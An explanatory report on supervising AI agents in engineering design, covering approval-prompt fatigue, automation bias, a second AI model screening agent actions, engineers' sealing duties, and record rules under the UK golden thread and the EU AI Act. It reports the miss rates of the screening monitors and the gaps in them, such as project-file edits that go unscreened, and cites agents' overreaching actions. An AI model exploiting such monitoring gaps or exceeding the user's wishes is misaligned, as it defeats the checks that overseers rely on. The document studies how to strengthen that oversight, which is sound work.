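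With automatic screening, a second AI model responds to approval prompts instead of the user. In the same snapshot, the second model approved 713 of the other 720 actions. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

A programmer can also let the agent finish and then review the whole change, usually as a "diff", a list of the lines added and removed. This works well for code edits, because the old version still exists, but badly for a command that deletes a customer database, because the damage is already done and may leave no trace in the code.

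### How often people approve

Anthropic's auto mode post says that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. At some point, 62% of users had either switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

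Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, from start to stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

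People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these interruptions were real supervision, but the percentages don't measure how many dangerous actions people stopped.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

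Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers read approval prompts carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers of safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports and does not explain this result, but the result is still a reason to doubt that engineers will read prompts carefully just because lives depend on their work.

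### What a 97% approval rate can show

People may approve 97% of requests because they have stopped looking, or because nearly all the requests are fine. The rate alone can't separate these explanations. Let b be the share of requests that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, and f the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then

approval rate = b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f).

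Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and people refuse 3% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then 96.9% if they catch every dangerous request and 97.0% if they catch none.

To measure d, someone has to plant dangerous requests and count the refusals. To estimate b, an expert has to examine a random sample of the requests, including those that people approved.

Anthropic ran a planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, because about five in six testers who saw the command early did not refuse it.

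These testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing prompts with its own screening. Even if people protecting their own work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss almost 60% of them.

There is also good evidence that most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 99.1% of requests in real use. It refused 90.3% of the actions in a synthetic test set of overeager actions, such as sending data where the user had not intended. A reviewer can approve almost everything and still catch most of the dangerous actions. Both explanations of the 97% are probably right: most requests are harmless, and most people have stopped reading them closely.

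People do object when they have something to judge. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Many of them may have preferred another approach, but they must have read the plan to know that.

People can also read a request and agree to something they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 people who decided on every action approved these seven 40% of the time, but their approval varied widely by action. Of the 34, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

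Another group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw fewer prompts than the first group but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. Still, it does not support the idea that people will read prompts more carefully if there are fewer of them.

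### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention.

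The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem that the machine failed to flag. An engineer makes the first mistake by approving a wrong load, and may make the second by trusting an automatic code check because it lists no violations. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort.

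Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors averaged 73.3% and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Only half of their cases came with flawed suggestions, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

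Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate percentages of tumour cells with AI advice. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong advice about 7% of the time, although the advice improved their performance overall. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported the same 7% figure and found that time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but also reported that there may have been too few of them to tell. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

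Engineers can be too sceptical as well. *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 90 participants chose between pairs of jet engine brackets. They saw each bracket's shape, its mass and how far it moved under load, and a suggestion from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When one bracket was objectively better, participants followed the suggestion less than expected and often did worse as a result. Showing them a similar design as an explanation made no detectable difference.

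The studies disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Structural engineers checking their own beams might therefore do better than Anthropic's testers. The doctors in Pakistan are a reason not to rely on this, since diagnosis is their own field.

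People's responses may also depend on what information they have when asked. In the bracket experiments, the evidence appeared beside the suggestion, and the pathologists had made an estimate before the AI advice changed it. A prompt showing only "set load to 20" gives an engineer nothing to compare the number with. A firm could have the engineer enter the expected load before seeing the agent's figure.

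### Screening by a second AI

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without screening. Most other actions go to a second model, which screens them quickly and then reviews any it flagged more carefully. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

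The published error rates depend heavily on the test. Besides the two companies' own results, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks in managing computer systems.

| Test of automatic screening | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real actions by its employees | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
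| Anthropic: real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% missed |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to the testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| OpenAI: synthetic overeager actions | not stated | 9.7% missed |
| Machine Heart: ambiguous tasks | 128 scenarios | 81% missed |

The 17% comes from real behaviour, but from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model flagged the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The 81% is a poor guide to ordinary work because the testers chose unclear cases. Their test did reveal a gap, since many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without screening.

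The second model caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the model alone to 89.6%. The testers refused 13.6% of all the planted commands but only about 5% of those the model missed, so the two checks tended to miss the same ones.

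The software developer Simon Willison accepts that screening is better than constant confirmation, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but in August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that most Claude apps would follow. An engineer who connects Claude to a design model may therefore see far fewer prompts than a year ago.

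### From code to buildings

Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review it before release. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who program with AI, 73.3% said they check AI-written code by running it, and only 25% thoroughly read every line first. A programmer who approves a bad edit may find out minutes later, when a test fails. But all but one of the 116 had accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug.

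Engineers cannot run a building the way programmers run code to see whether it works, and running the solver does not reveal a wrong load. The load figure is tested only when people fill the floor of the finished building.

Chip design may be a closer comparison, because a manufacturer can't easily correct a chip after making it. None of the engineers interviewed for *Controlling Context* (2025), who write software and design chips, saw inaccuracy as a reason to avoid AI. They have reason to be confident, because checking takes up more than half of the total effort in chip development and regularly catches errors. A structural design firm that is equally relaxed about AI needs comparably thorough checks later on.

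Automatic screening doesn't transfer well to engineering design software either. Anthropic's version checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and changing a floor load from 30 to 20 is none of these. The screening model also isn't given what the agent has read. Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent names a job to cancel, the model can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. The same would be true of the 20. The small program suggested earlier, which compares each load with an agreed list, would be more useful.

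The earlier cost example assumed that approval prompts catch 40% of dangerous beam errors, which gave an expected cost of $13,500 with prompts alone. At the measured rate of 13.6%, that cost rises to about $18,780, only slightly less than the $20,000 for no check. At the 5% that testers managed late in a session, it is $20,500, so the prompts cost more than they save. A firm's real rate could be higher or lower, because a wrong load may be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, but an engineer knows more about loads than a paid tester knows about an unfamiliar project.

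For sixty beams, one table is likely to work better than sixty prompts. It could list each room's purpose, the old load, the new load and the document the agent took it from. The high rejection rate for plans supports this, as does Wu and colleagues' finding that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar check in the electrical design for a home heat pump. The AI's proposal was plausible but omitted electrical code requirements, and the designer found the gaps by questioning its assumptions.

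The firm should decide which changes no agent may make, because Yan's participants rarely chose "never" when the decision was theirs. Anyone the firm also expects to watch the agent work needs to know beforehand what should make them stop it, just as the site staff at Nicoll Highway needed to.

A design firm can measure its own catch rate as Anthropic did, by planting errors only in the text the engineer sees, so that no wrong value enters the model. It should mix the planted errors with correct requests and count false alarms, because someone who refuses everything would also catch every error. If engineers caught 20 of 50 planted load errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 28% and 54%. In the cost example, prompts used alone pay for themselves when the catch rate is above 7.5%, so even a test this small would show whether they were worth keeping.

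## The engineer's seal: is reviewing finished AI work enough?

Even if a firm knows how many planted errors its engineers catch, one of those engineers still has to seal the drawings. US laws require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of design work, and to sign and seal the resulting reports, calculations and drawings (Construction Specifications Institute [CSI], 2024).

Responsible charge usually means direct control and personal supervision of the engineering. By sealing a drawing, the engineer certifies having had that control and accepts responsibility for the result. An engineer who seals a beam design without taking part in it therefore breaks the rule, even if the beam is sound.

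AI agents make this rule hard to apply. An agent can resize sixty beams in minutes and deliver finished drawings. If an engineer then checks every beam thoroughly, it isn't obvious whether they were ever in responsible charge.

### One document checked, the other skimmed

The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on anonymous cases. These opinions interpret the society's code of ethics and do not bind courts or licensing boards. One of them, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), deals directly with AI. NSPE's newsletter *PE Matters* (2025) announced it in September 2025.

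In the case, an environmental engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had recently retired. The engineer used AI for both jobs, with a drafting tool that was new to the market and to the engineer.

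For the report, the engineer gave the AI the client's information, refined the draft with a few prompts, checked key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases. The engineer gave the design documents only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client was satisfied with the report apart from minor edits, but said it seemed to have two different authors. The client also found that the design documents had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

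The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical, because the engineer was competent and had checked the text thoroughly. But the engineer had put the client's private information into an open AI system without permission, and had not cited the necessary technical sources.
2. Using AI to draft the design was not unethical in itself. The engineer acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the documents.
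3. The engineer had no general duty to tell the client about the AI, although a contract could create one. The board advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The third conclusion conflicts with the discussion, in which the board argues that AI had shaped both documents so much that the code's rule on giving credit called for disclosure. Disclosure would probably make little difference to safety. A client who knows that AI drew the plans may look harder but still doesn't know which dimension is wrong. This client found the errors without being told, but the owner of a small apartment block might not have noticed a missing safety feature.

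### Enough scrutiny, or involvement from the start?

The board writes that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". If that is the whole requirement, the engineer's mistake was skimming the design, and a thorough review would have been enough. But the board also cites the definition in NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, under which the engineer should be active "from conception to completion". Reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" does not meet that definition, so even a perfect review of the finished design might not be enough.

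The two statements are compatible if the engineer directs the AI throughout, as they would a tool or a junior engineer. The board compares it to an intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the AI's output, and accepts it only after understanding it. The final review is then the last step in a longer process of supervision. The report in Case 24-2 fits this description fairly well. The engineer had observed the site for more than a year, supplied the information and refined the draft, and the board held that the report stayed under the engineer's direction and control.

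The AI can also be seen as an outside author, whose work an engineer cannot simply seal. In NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (Case 20-2), a public agency's staff decided how to repair each section of its underground utility lines, then hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to do the design, and had directed and reviewed the drawings. The board still concluded that sealing them would be unethical because the agency had made the engineering decisions, and it called sealing in such cases "plan-stamping". If an agent chooses the framing, the loads and the steel, and an engineer sees only the finished drawings, the engineer is in much the same position.

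The comparison is imperfect, because the firm's engineer never received the data on the condition of the lines and so could not have verified the agency's choices, whereas an engineer reviewing an AI agent's work usually has the brief and the soil report. The agency also had its own engineers who could seal the drawings. An AI agent has no licence, so if the reviewing engineer can't seal its design, someone has to redo it.

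NSPE's board has changed its position on this before. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm trusted his staff and sealed plans he had no time to review in detail. The board found this unethical, and interpreted "direction and control" so strictly that an engineer would have had to do all the work personally. Many engineers objected that this didn't match normal practice. In 1990, *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6) relaxed the standard, allowing engineers to seal plans that they or their staff had produced with computer-aided drafting and design software, as long as the plans were "checked and reviewed by the engineer in some detail". NSPE's current definition, revised in 2019, is stricter again, according to a footnote to Case 20-2.

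Case 90-6 gives weaker support for sealing an AI agent's work than it seems to. In both of its examples, a person used the software to prepare the documents, either the engineer or someone under the engineer's control. The board also required the engineer to direct the work and warned against accepting a solution that the engineer doesn't fully understand just because the system has been reliable.

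State law can be more permissive. A Utah statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, lets an engineer seal plans prepared by another licensed professional, or by a person exempt from licensing, after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. The statute refers to people, so it doesn't settle whether an engineer could seal an AI's design on the same terms. But it shows that US law sometimes accepts a thorough review of finished work as enough.

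### Direction throughout the work

North Carolina's rule is closer to NSPE's stricter definition. Under the North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, an engineer who delegates work must have the authority to change or reject it, and must use that authority "throughout the development of the work". The engineer must also know the project's needs and limits, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. In a dispute, the engineer must prove responsible charge.

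In July 2025 the state's licensing board, NCBELS, explained how this rule applies to AI. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require the engineer to control the work directly, oversee all the data that goes into the AI, and be able to reproduce the output without AI.

If the agent took a wrong floor load from an old drawing, reproducing the output would not expose the error. The guidelines offer better protection by allowing engineers to use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. But this wording assumes that the engineer supplies the data. An agent that searches a project folder finds its own data, so the engineer has to verify the numbers it picked out as well as the documents in the folder.

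To meet the requirement to reproduce the output, it should be enough for an engineer to show, without the AI, that the chosen design works. An engineer can recalculate a beam by hand, or a frame with a solver, but could hardly repeat an AI's search through hundreds of possible buildings.

Clicking through sixty approval prompts is poor evidence that an engineer directed the work, even though it would seem to satisfy the rule because the engineer examined the work in progress and has a log of doing so. In Anthropic's test, people refused few of the dangerous commands they were shown.

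Early involvement does help with one kind of mistake. A missing safety feature is hard to notice on a finished drawing because nothing marks where it should be. An engineer who lists the required features before the AI starts can check the drawing against the list. But the designers of Sleipner A directed their work from start to finish and still trusted a faulty analysis.

The engineer who seals the design cannot also provide the independent review. The American Council of Engineering Companies' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) blurs these roles by suggesting "independent review by the person in responsible charge". That person may be independent of the AI, but is not independent of the instructions they gave it.

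For safety, it matters more which decisions the engineer makes than whether he or she watches every step. If the engineer sets the loads, spans and design rules for the sixty beams, lets the agent choose the steel and then checks the result, the important judgements are the engineer's own. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* describes a similar division, in which a surveyor's judgement frames the work at the start and the surveyor takes responsibility for the result at the end. (RICS is the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors.)

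If the agent chose the loads, an engineer doing a thorough review has to start by working them out again. That means redoing part of the design, which is much closer to responsible charge than checking only that a drawing is consistent with itself. An engineer who wants to be safe under North Carolina's rule should still choose the loads before the agent starts.

### What professional bodies require

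Professional bodies agree that a person stays responsible for AI-assisted work, but they differ widely on what that person must write down or tell the client. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI cannot be held accountable or replace an engineer's judgement, but it doesn't require records or disclosure. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software, which engineers may use if they review the output. The board saw no need for a new rule.

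NCEES, the national council of US engineering and surveying boards, goes further in its 2025 position statement, which calls for independent checks before anyone uses AI output and for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shares the statement with the state's engineers but notes that Idaho has not made it law.

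Architects have a general duty that also covers their use of AI. My Construction Expert quotes the code of the American Institute of Architects (AIA), which requires the skill that architects of good standing in the same locality ordinarily apply. This standard changes as architects' usual practice changes, so if most local architects come to check AI-drawn stairs by hand, an architect who doesn't may fall below it.

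The RICS standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), is much more demanding. It has bound RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It governs surveyors, whose work includes valuing and inspecting buildings, and not structural engineers as such. It applies whenever an AI output has a material impact on a service, for example by recommending which part of a building to investigate for a fault.

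For each such output, a qualified and named surveyor must prepare or supervise a written decision on its reliability, and accept responsibility for its use. The decision must state the assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. The firm must also keep a register of its AI systems and review its list of AI risks at least every quarter. Before using AI, it must tell clients in writing when and why it will do so, and whether they can opt out.

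| Document | Records of AI use | Disclosure to the client | Who must review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Advises rigorous verification, but sets no AI record rule | Only if the contract requires it; otherwise encouraged | The engineer in responsible charge |
| ASCE policy | None | None | No procedure |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors opinion | None | None | The engineer who seals |
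| NCEES statement | Methods, data sources and assumptions | None | A licensed professional |
| NCBELS guidelines | Inputs, outputs, methods, tool assessments and validation | None | The engineer in responsible charge |
| Pullinger and Rowlands, for RICS | Written reliability decision, AI register and risk register | Required in writing, in advance | A named, qualified surveyor |

RICS lets firms check random samples at regular intervals, instead of writing a decision on every item, for automated work and large volumes of output. Sampling works well for common errors. If an agent gets 5% of door labels wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. But if it makes a dangerous error in 0.1% of beams, the same sample has only about a 6% chance of including one. Structural members would therefore need a check of every item, even where the rules allow a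 sample.

### Insurance

Under the RICS standard, a firm's contract terms must state how far its professional indemnity insurance covers the use of AI, if that information is available. Before buying an AI system, the firm must also ask the supplier in writing about the type and extent of its liability. If the supplier gives little or no answer, the firm must record the resulting risks. A briefing by the law firm CMS, *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), notes that the new requirements also matter to insurers and brokers.

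The standard should also make the consequences of a mistake easier to predict. RICS will consider it in disciplinary proceedings and expects judges to do the same. Kolstad and colleagues showed that firms may take too little care when they can't tell what a court will require. Surveyors now have fairly detailed guidance on this, while American engineers who rely on ASCE's policy have almost none. Insurers could also use the written reliability decisions to judge how well a firm supervises its AI.

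None of this makes the software vendor share responsibility for a bad design. A separate NSPE position statement argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers, which would be a step towards shared responsibility.

### Discipline

US licensing boards do not appear to have disciplined any engineer over an AI-generated design. The nearest case comes from patent law. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US patent office publicly reprimanded a California attorney for submitting a document with citations that AI had invented. The citations were to the record of the patent in dispute, so anyone who looked them up would have found the problem. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) reports that the attorney had used a second AI tool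 to review the work of the first, but the false citations still reached the court.

Engineering boards have long disciplined engineers for what they seal, and they can act before anyone is hurt. In a *Final Order*, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE) fined an engineer $1,000 for sealing a materially deficient fire alarm design for a condominium in Surfside. It also ordered the engineer to pay about $1,558 in costs and restricted them from fire alarm work. The charge was negligence, which AI drafting would not have excused. The fine is less than the $3,000 assumed earlier for one independent review, so the licence restriction is probably the stronger deterrent.

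Using a seal can also be improper whatever the quality of the work. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* describes a case in the US Virgin Islands in which an engineer let someone else use his seal on land surveys. The engineer had taken no part in the surveys and had never visited the properties. The man who used the seal told the board that "everyone does it".

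Boards rarely learn how a design came about. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by an official of North Carolina's board, reports 164 cases in the 2025 financial year. About 65% were against licensed people and firms, which is fewer than three cases per thousand among the board's 41,369 licensees. Almost half of the engineering cases began with a complaint from the public, and only 5% came from building inspection departments.

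A homeowner can complain about a cracked wall but cannot tell whether an engineer directed an AI agent or merely sealed its drawings. North Carolina addresses this by putting the burden of proof on the engineer. An engineer who kept no record of the inputs and checks may be unable to show responsible charge, even if the design is sound.

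## Records for later: the UK golden thread and the EU AI Act

A licensing board may ask an engineer for records a year or two after a design is finished, and residents of a block of flats may need them decades later. England now requires a lasting digital record for its tallest residential buildings, and the European Union's AI Act requires logs of what some AI systems do. Neither rule was written with design agents in mind or guarantees that anyone could find out ten years later why an agent changed a floor load.

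### The golden thread

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The government commissioned Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, to review building safety. Her report recommended a "golden thread" of information about each high-rise residential building, from design through to occupation. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Government response to residents voice, golden thread information and the duties* (2023) describes the new rules for occupied buildings as a fundamental part of her recommendations. Parliament put them into law through the *Building Safety Act 2022*.

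In England, the golden thread covers "higher-risk buildings", mainly residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) explains that the record must show that the building complied with building regulations during construction, management and refurbishment. It must also help those responsible identify and manage the risks of spreading fire and structural collapse. They should store it as structured digital information, so a set of scanned drawings would not be enough.

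HSE's *Storing your building's information* lists the people who keep the record in turn: clients, principal designers, principal contractors and accountable persons. The principal designer is in charge of design, the principal contractor is in charge of construction, and an accountable person is usually the owner or manager responsible for the shared parts of the finished building. The requirement to keep the record took effect on 1 October 2023, according to *Building Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. More detailed rules for accountable persons, the *Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024*, followed on 16 January 2024. Mishcon de Reya adds that an accountable person who gives up a building without handing over the record can face a fine and up to two years in prison.

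The record supports two compulsory approvals, known as gateways. Before construction starts, the client must show the Building Safety Regulator that the design complies with building regulations. After that, the team must log any important change to the approved design and the reason for it, and the regulator must approve a major change before anyone builds it. When the work is finished, the client applies for a completion certificate with documents showing the building as built, and hands the golden thread to the accountable person. Residents cannot lawfully move in until the regulator issues the certificate.

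The golden thread therefore allows checks in both senses of "afterwards". At the gateway before construction, a reviewer who reads the design load of the floor beam in the invented example can still notice that it is 20 instead of 30. Years later, a surveyor can compare the same figure with how people use the room, find that the floor is too weak and have it strengthened. Both can find the error from the result, without knowing how it got there.

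The record contains much less about the process. The English rules require a procedure that shows who changed the golden thread and when. If an engineer's AI agent made the change under the engineer's account, the record would list the engineer. That is right for deciding who is responsible, but the record would not show that an agent took the load from an old drawing.

There is little public evidence on how well the golden thread worked in 2025 and 2026. Most of the debate was about approval before construction, which often took far longer than the 12-week target for new buildings. Those delays show that the regulator struggled to process applications, but they don't show whether the records were accurate or helped anyone find an unsafe design. A better test would be to pick finished buildings at random and ask each owner for the design load of one floor and the calculation behind it.

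Local Government Lawyer reports that the Construction Leadership Council, an industry body, published practical advice on the golden thread in August 2024. One part covers design and construction, and another covers occupation. In June 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) published guidance on a similar record for Wales. It already applies to clients for higher-risk building work, but duties on accountable persons during occupation depend on further legislation.

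### What the AI Act requires of logs and people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers records, but it regulates the AI system itself, whatever the system is used to produce. Its strictest duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it professionally. In design, Autodesk or Anthropic might be the provider and an engineering firm the deployer.

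Four articles of the Act matter most here:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people recognise risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article explicitly mentions automation bias.
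- Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs under the deployer's control. It also requires deployers to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 12 leaves the contents of most logs fairly open. It gives a specific list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm each match separately. If similar rules applied to beam design, a log would have to show the load, its source and the engineers who checked it. A log with much less detail might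 satisfy Article 12's general wording.

Limiting the duty to records "under their control" can also leave the evidence split between companies. If an engineer uses an outside AI model to edit a design in Revit, the AI company may hold the conversation while the design firm holds the Revit model and Revit's own records. Each could meet its duty by keeping its own part, but an investigator would need both.

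### Is design software high-risk?

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the product laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts or pressure equipment. Or it can be intended for one of the uses in Annex III. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses.

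Ordinary building design software fits neither description. An AI system that controls a lift's emergency brake could be a safety component of the lift, but an agent that sizes the beams around the lift shaft is not part of any product listed in Annex I. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components used to manage and operate things such as road traffic and water supply, so it does not cover an agent that helps to design a road bridge.

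*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The regulation's introduction says that systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience do not have a safety function, and it leaves the provider to determine the system's intended purpose.

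A wrong floor load can endanger people, so a design agent might meet the part of the definition about failure. It still would not be high-risk unless it were also part of a listed product or had a listed use. The wording creates an odd incentive, because a vendor describes a safety function when it sells an AI program to find unsafe beams but not when it sells an agent to save drafting time, even though only the agent can put a wrong load into the model. Aviation, by contrast, sets stricter requirements for tools that can insert errors.

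AI that reviews plans for a public authority is probably outside the high-risk group too. After dealing with high-risk systems, the amending regulation gives tools that assess public permit applications as an example of bias in "other AI systems". The classification is not completely settled, because the European Commission published draft guidelines on it at about the same time, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

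The amended Article 4 applies to design firms in the EU whatever the classification. It requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, taking into account their training and how they will use it. The firm does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding. A short course on how agents misread loads might satisfy the duty, but the trial with doctors in Pakistan is a reason not to expect too much from training.

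### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The logging and oversight duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and some national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems with a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

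Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. That exemption could last for years for a conventional program, but it might end quickly for a product whose vendor replaces the language model several times a year, depending on what counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

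The amendments also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, so the detailed rules for AI in construction machines will come through machinery law. The Commission must add requirements to that law that correspond to the AI Act's, including those on keeping logs, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The law may therefore require logs from an AI safety system on an excavator, though it does not require them from the agent that designed the excavation.

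### Six months against 15 or 30 years

The six-month minimum for keeping logs still applies. Articles 19 and 26 both set it, and none of the 47 recitals explaining the 2026 amendments mentions a change to it.

Building defects can lead to claims years after the work is finished. Section 135 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* allows 15 years for claims under the Defective Premises Act 1972, which requires those who build or design homes to make them fit to live in. The previous limit was six years. If the right to claim under the main section of the 1972 Act arose before 28 June 2022, the period is 30 years. Both periods run from the completion of the work, according to the law firm RWK Goodman (2025).

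These longer periods apply to dwellings, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Civil legal action for residential building defects* (2023), so a claim about an office floor normally follows the older rules. Collyer Bristow gives the older limits as six years for most contracts, 12 years for contracts under seal, and an outer limit of 15 years for negligence that does not involve personal injury. A person hurt by a collapsing floor normally has three years from the injury to claim, however old the building is.

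| Record or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act | At least six months |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system under the AI Act | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Claim for breach of contract in England | Six years, or 12 for a contract under seal |
| Claim over a defective home | 15 years |
| Claim over an older defective home | 30 years |
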